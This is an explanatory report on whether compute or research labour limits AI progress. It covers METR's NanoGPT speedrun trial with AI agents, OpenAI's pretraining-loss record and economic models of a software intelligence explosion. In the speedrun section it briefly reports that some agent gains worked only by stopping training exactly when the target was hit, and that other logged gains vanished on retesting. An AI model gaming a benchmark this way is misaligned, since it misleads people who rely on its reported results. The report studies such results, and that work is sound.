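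The evidence on losing resources comes mostly from a few interviews. The five researchers Forethought interviewed expected computing power to limit a much larger digital workforce. But one of the two people METR interviewed about a small public project said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both answers can be right, because a test in that project costs less than a dollar in chip time, while one at a frontier developer can cost millions.

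Developers could help by asking a larger group how much progress they would lose with half the chips, and how much with half the staff. The answers would be guesses, but records alone can't settle the question because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has recently had to work with half the chips.

### Giving agents a research budget

The small project, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to METR (2026), AI agents had set four of the recent records by April. The contest resembles the small trial runs that developers use to test ideas, and some of its results have spread. For example, many others have adopted Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights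 that contributors first developed for the speedrun.

In July 2026, METR used the contest to compare agents with people. It first estimated how much work people needed for each 1% speedup. The two contributors it interviewed estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total. Those records gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record since January 2025, adjusted the result to match the interviews, and arrived at 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1%.

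METR then ran six AI models, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each run had 32 H100s and a limit of $10,000 over five days, covering both the agent and its experiments. METR repeated the promising results many times to rule out lucky ones, then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human contributors achieve the same speedup. The agent makes more progress per dollar than people do below that budget, and less above it.

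GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The gains in their logs disappeared when METR repeated the tests. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR equates these speedups to one or two human contributions.

The horizon depends heavily on what human progress costs, as METR's alternative calculations show:

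| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle row could easily be wrong, since it relies on people's memories of how long they worked. METR's estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one of them spent thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the work of people who tried but never set a record. A higher human cost would make the agents look better but wouldn't change the speedup they achieved.

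Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 when a run used its full $10,000 budget. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs, and set 25 records between them. One agent run therefore used about as much chip time as both people together, but found improvements worth one or two records. People mostly tested their ideas on a single GPU and moved to a full server for the final runs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, many of which differed only in a few settings.

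METR blames part of this waste on its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to all 32 GPUs. But it doubts that experiments that used less compute would have led to a much larger speedup, because the agents tended to run out of good ideas. The project's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The acceptable ideas accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the others worked only because they stopped training at the exact moment the model reached the target.

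METR increased the hardware it gave agents from one server with eight H100s to four such servers, and added tools for running experiments in parallel. The agents then spent less time waiting and used up their inference budget about twice as fast. They also seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. These observations are informal, and METR has not published a comparison of the speedups with eight and 32 GPUs. They suggest that four times as many chips let an agent work about twice as fast, but they are weak evidence about whether it finds better ideas.

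For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought about the same gain. If that pattern continued, going from $10,000 to $100,000 would add only about as much as going from $1,000 to $10,000. METR tested each model in only one long run, so luck could explain some of the differences between models. It also tested only agents working alone, and a person who chose the direction and left the tuning to an agent might do better than a person or an agent alone.

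The contest is easier than research at a frontier developer in two ways. A timed run at record 78 uses about 0.19 H100-hours, or 59 cents at the late-November rent, so $8,000 buys almost 14,000 runs. A program can also check the result, which is a single number. The contest is harder in another way, because dozens of people had already removed most of the obvious inefficiencies.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

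The quality of the models is a more direct measure of research output. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning. The record uses log-perplexity, also called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text.

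OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40% (e⁻⁰·⁹¹). The probability is 47% at a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics.

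*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record of 13 models' losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

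How much more computing would that take? Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training compute grows. A common form is

loss = floor + k × (effective compute)⁻ᵃ

Here k is a constant, and the floor is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because some text is unpredictable. Effective compute is the FLOP used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. Steady growth in effective compute should make loss fall more and more slowly, so the recent acceleration is surprising.

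Nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for its code or the exponent a. The table uses an assumed exponent of 0.15, in line with published scaling laws, and an assumed starting loss of 0.90. It shows how fast effective compute would have to grow to produce the two rates Cotra and Denain found.

| Assumed floor | Growth per year at the 2022–2025 rate | Growth per year at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
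| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.7-fold | 130-fold |

For comparison, OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. METR estimates that better methods have cut the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's training runs had grown as fast as its total compute, their effective compute, which combines growth in compute with gains from better methods, would have grown about tenfold a year.

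By that standard, the slow years before 2026 need explaining as much as the fast months since. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In those years, OpenAI used its growing compute for other things, especially improving reasoning models through reinforcement learning, and for serving customers. GPT-4o probably took about as many FLOP to train as GPT-4.

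gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds an explanation on this. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements that people had made in the meantime, and then trained larger models with computing power that it already had. Loss would then fall quickly for a while without any recent speedup in research, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

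This explanation fits the timing and requires no new assumptions about agents. It is most plausible if the floor is low. With a floor of 0.5 or more, OpenAI would need unusually large gains in training compute or methods, although two years of delayed improvements could account for some of those gains. Agents may also have helped, since researchers began using them heavily in 2026. The loss record doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because more chips, better methods and heavier use of agents all arrived within a few months of each other.

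Better data is another possible cause. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every kind of combination of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 11 hours on one H100 at an MFU of 25%, so the balance could be different at the frontier. If it is similar there, the NanoGPT trial left out the larger source of progress, because the contest fixes the dataset.

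Some of the acceleration could come from how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI has also changed how it divides text into tokens. Splitting the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so a model's average loss per token can change even if it handles the code equally well. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

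Techkoll reports that two other measures of progress, Epoch AI's and METR's indexes of model capabilities, did not accelerate when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of output, such as written reasoning, and that improving at this can raise test scores even when loss barely changes. They raised the possibility that OpenAI relied more on such gains before 2026 and more on pretraining since, which would leave the overall pace about the same.

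Evidence from Anthropic also shows that loss misses capability gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities but hardly changed the loss. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling steadily. The companies used different test texts, so their loss values cannot be compared directly.

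Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would let outsiders begin to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute would be enough to explain the fall in loss. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data. Working out whether people or agents found them would take a different record, such as the share of technical advances that came from AI, which Cunningham and colleagues have asked developers to publish.

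## Whether compute or researchers limit progress: economic estimates and models

OpenAI and Anthropic have added chips, staff and coding agents at the same time, so we can't tell from their records how much adding only one of these would increase their research. Economists have tried to estimate this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The answer matters most if AI agents multiply the research workforce within a year or two while the number of chips hardly changes.

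### How well labour can stand in for compute

The output here is the amount of effective research a developer does. The inputs are research compute, K, and research labour, L, which can come from people or from AI agents. The usual formula is

research = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight a determines how heavily compute counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula assumes that σ stays constant, even when there is far more of one input than the other.

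Suppose labour and compute each start at one unit and have equal weights, which gives one unit of research. Labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and research rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8 units. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Elasticity | Research with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
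|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If compute and labour are complements, a fixed amount of compute limits how much research can be done, however much labour is added. When the elasticity is near zero, adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing.

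Small changes in labour provide little evidence about the elasticity. Doubling labour raises research 1.46-fold if the elasticity is 2 and 1.33-fold if it is 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect in any company's results.

### What four developers bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how developers changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed, because no developer has multiplied its staff by ten while its chips stayed the same. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023.

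They assume that each company does its research as cheaply as it can. Such a company adds compute until the last dollar spent on chips brings as much research as the last dollar spent on wages. Applied to the formula above, this condition gives

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

Here H is the number of human staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a FLOP. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 uses about 2% more compute per employee, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 uses about 0.5% more. So the elasticity is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from GPU rental rates.

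The slope was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee.

### Why larger experiments reverse the answer

But a FLOP may not buy as much research as it used to. As the largest models grow, a test that says something useful about them may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. That number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The equation gains a term:

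ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages double, the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, and research compute per employee rises 400-fold. Labour becomes 20 times as expensive relative to compute, so the elasticity is ln 400 ÷ ln 20, or 2.

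If the company's largest training run grew 1,000-fold over the same years, a test near that size now takes 1,000 times as many FLOP at a tenth of the price per FLOP. It costs 100 times as much as before, and 50 times as much relative to wages. The number of such tests per employee has fallen only 2.5-fold, so the elasticity is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 50, or about 0.23.

The data can't support a choice between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. It did, which seems to favour the second version. But they had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation. If headcounts had never changed, that equation would have given an estimate of exactly zero,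 whatever the true elasticity.

It is also doubtful that the ratio of development compute to final training compute is fixed. At the Allen Institute for AI, this ratio rose more than fourfold between an earlier family of models and OLMo 3.

The first estimate also has problems. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, which would make the inputs weak complements. Developers may also have bought more compute because they had learned that larger models work better, not because it was cheap. Neither estimate is strong evidence about the true elasticity, but comparing them shows that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

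### Advances that pay off only at scale

If a new method helped small and large models equally, researchers could find it with small tests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important methods did not help both equally. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

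Researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

The rest of the gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating these results to the training budgets of 2023 gives a gap of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that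 the researchers could account for.

A developer with fixed compute would gain less from new methods, because it couldn't train the larger models that benefit most from them. Its researchers would also have trouble recognising the best ideas, because small tests might not reveal them.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of how much progress research effort brings come from years when compute grew rapidly, so research effort would probably bring less progress if compute were fixed or grew slowly.

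The extrapolation is long. The largest transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million weights, and training it at the usual 20 tokens per weight takes roughly 100,000 times less computation than a 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, which Patel and Han found to be a larger source of progress than model designs and training methods.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models but suggest another reason for this. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because those were the runs they were planning. If their number of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

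### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson makes the fullest case against compute being a binding limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI methods without any new hardware. Sceptics often borrow an elasticity of substitution from another industry, such as one estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that, if compute and research labour are weighted equally, this value would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers there were.

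Davidson gives several reasons to distrust applying such estimates to AI research. Most of them come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company, and the median answer was six times.

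Elasticity estimates tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

More efficient methods also let a developer run more experiments on the same chips. If methods become twice as efficient, training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, so the developer can run twice as many experiments of that kind. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are those near the size of the largest models, which grow as methods improve. Davidson argues that the world can run far fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed.

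That is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but it holds only if the measured progress came from research. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of it came from using a few old ideas at ever larger scale. Progress could then have looked steady while researchers found fewer important new ideas.

More capable researchers could also choose better experiments and stop failing ones early. Recent evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. *MLS-Bench* (2026) normally gives an agent three full training runs of a model with 345 million weights. In one experiment, five agents could instead divide the compute of the first two runs among smaller tests as they liked. They often did worse than with the standard set-up, and had trouble choosing informative tests and drawing sound conclusions from the results. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions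 in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both results can be right, because making one good decision is easier than planning a series of experiments.

Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow a software intelligence explosion at first but could stop it later. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that better methods will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In the earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson also named a second obstacle, the months it can take to train each new model. They thought developers could plausibly work around both limited compute and long training times.

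These ceilings depend heavily on the equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 drops from 32 times the present speed to 7.6 times. Estimates of how OpenAI divides its research spending between compute and staff suggest that two thirds is a reasonable weight for that company.

### What an experiment could settle

Those estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They express the return to research as a single number, r. If doubling research inputs doubles the efficiency of AI methods, r is 1, and an explosion needs an r above 1. For OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 they used yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency:

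r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

That is close to the threshold, and their estimates based on counts of published papers are above it. But these figures apply when compute grows along with labour. If the elasticity is 1 and compute is fixed, only the third of the effect that comes from labour remains. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates then all fall well below 1, and the one for OpenAI is about 0.3.

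They think that further analysis of existing data would reveal little and that experiments are the best next step. A company or university could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Others could test how many methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. OpenAI's rising number of experiments per researcher can't replace a randomized trial, because its supply of chips was growing too.

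Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would settle the whole question. Testing whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. A trial would also have to give teams very different compute budgets. A twofold difference would barely distinguish an elasticity of 2 from one of 0.5, but a tenfold difference should be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such a trial cheaper by using AI agents in place of human researchers. It would then be affordable to test large differences in the amount of labour, though the results might not apply to people. A survey of research managers would be even cheaper.

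### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already speeding up its own development, which they can do without knowing the elasticity. In their model, experimental compute tests new methods, inference compute runs AI agents that do research, and training compute turns better methods into more capable models. A shortage of any of the three could slow progress.

The loop at the centre of the model has three steps: better methods make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better methods. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. This requires

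return to research × effort gained per capability point × capability points gained from better methods > 1

To estimate the return to research, they assume that the efficiency of methods and research input both triple each year, which gives a return of ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. At that value, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to maintain the same rate of progress.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. Doubling the efficiency of methods should have the same effect as doubling compute, adding about 4.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, so each point must add about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to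 it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

A rough current estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

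Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and small changes to it can change the result a lot. They think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only 4%. The survey asked about people's productivity, but research effort also includes experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the elasticity is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But spreading the gain evenly across the points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each added 19%, which is above the threshold.

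The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for each of five estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly gain in the efficiency of methods | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
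| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the frontier | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, the value they use | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% |

The 9% figure would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if the yearly gain were tenfold. If the gain were only as large as in small models, which may be the relevant case if compute stopped growing, AI would have to help researchers several times as much as it does now. The evidence so far is somewhat against a self-sustaining acceleration, but it couldn't rule out one that began this year.

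Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration. AI may help with only some parts of research, such as making code run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. In that case, progress would speed up briefly, then slow down once those gains ran out.

### A model without experiments

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI's contribution to research into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. With fixed compute and staff, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips across more and more tasks.

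Tadepalli estimates a return for each part, and both returns must exceed 1. The efficiency of AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval: 0.45 to 2.52).

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

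When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which is a firmer result. Better measurements of how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would therefore help forecasters most.

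The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that it leaves out experimental compute, which could be one of the main obstacles to an explosion. A rough correction is to count OpenAI's compute as well as its staff as research inputs, using Ho and Whitfill's weights and growth rates. With this correction, inputs grew by 1.15 a year in logarithms instead of 0.86, which lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, before any allowance for compute being fixed in future. The 49% figure is therefore best read as applying to a world in which AI researchers never run short of chips for their experiments.

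### If compute grows more slowly

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for only a few more years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits the discovery of better methods. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

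Under that assumption, the efficiency of methods eventually grows in proportion to experimental compute. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by that efficiency, so if both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon does too. If the horizon doubles every seven months, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) requires 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years. At half that growth rate, it takes 8.6 years.

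As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods were the same. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as their model predicts, though the largest models did slightly worse than predicted. When they added human researchers as an input, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This version gives labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, and reversing the weights would bring the result a little closer to 50%.

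The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the benefit of extra compute also shrinks as models grow, even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

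The spending projections are already out of date, and recent progress doesn't fit the strict version of the model well. METR's revised data, which Tadepalli uses, show the time horizon doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. If the horizon depends only on compute, the exponential growth rate of research compute must have been about 1.5 times as high in the later period. But OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by only about two thirds in 2025, which would little more than double its computing power even after accounting for cheaper chips. Reasoning models may have brought a one-off gain, and results can lag behind compute purchases by a year or so. But if researchers and their AI agents contributed to progress beyond what the extra compute provided, a compute slowdown would delay AI by less than this model predicts.
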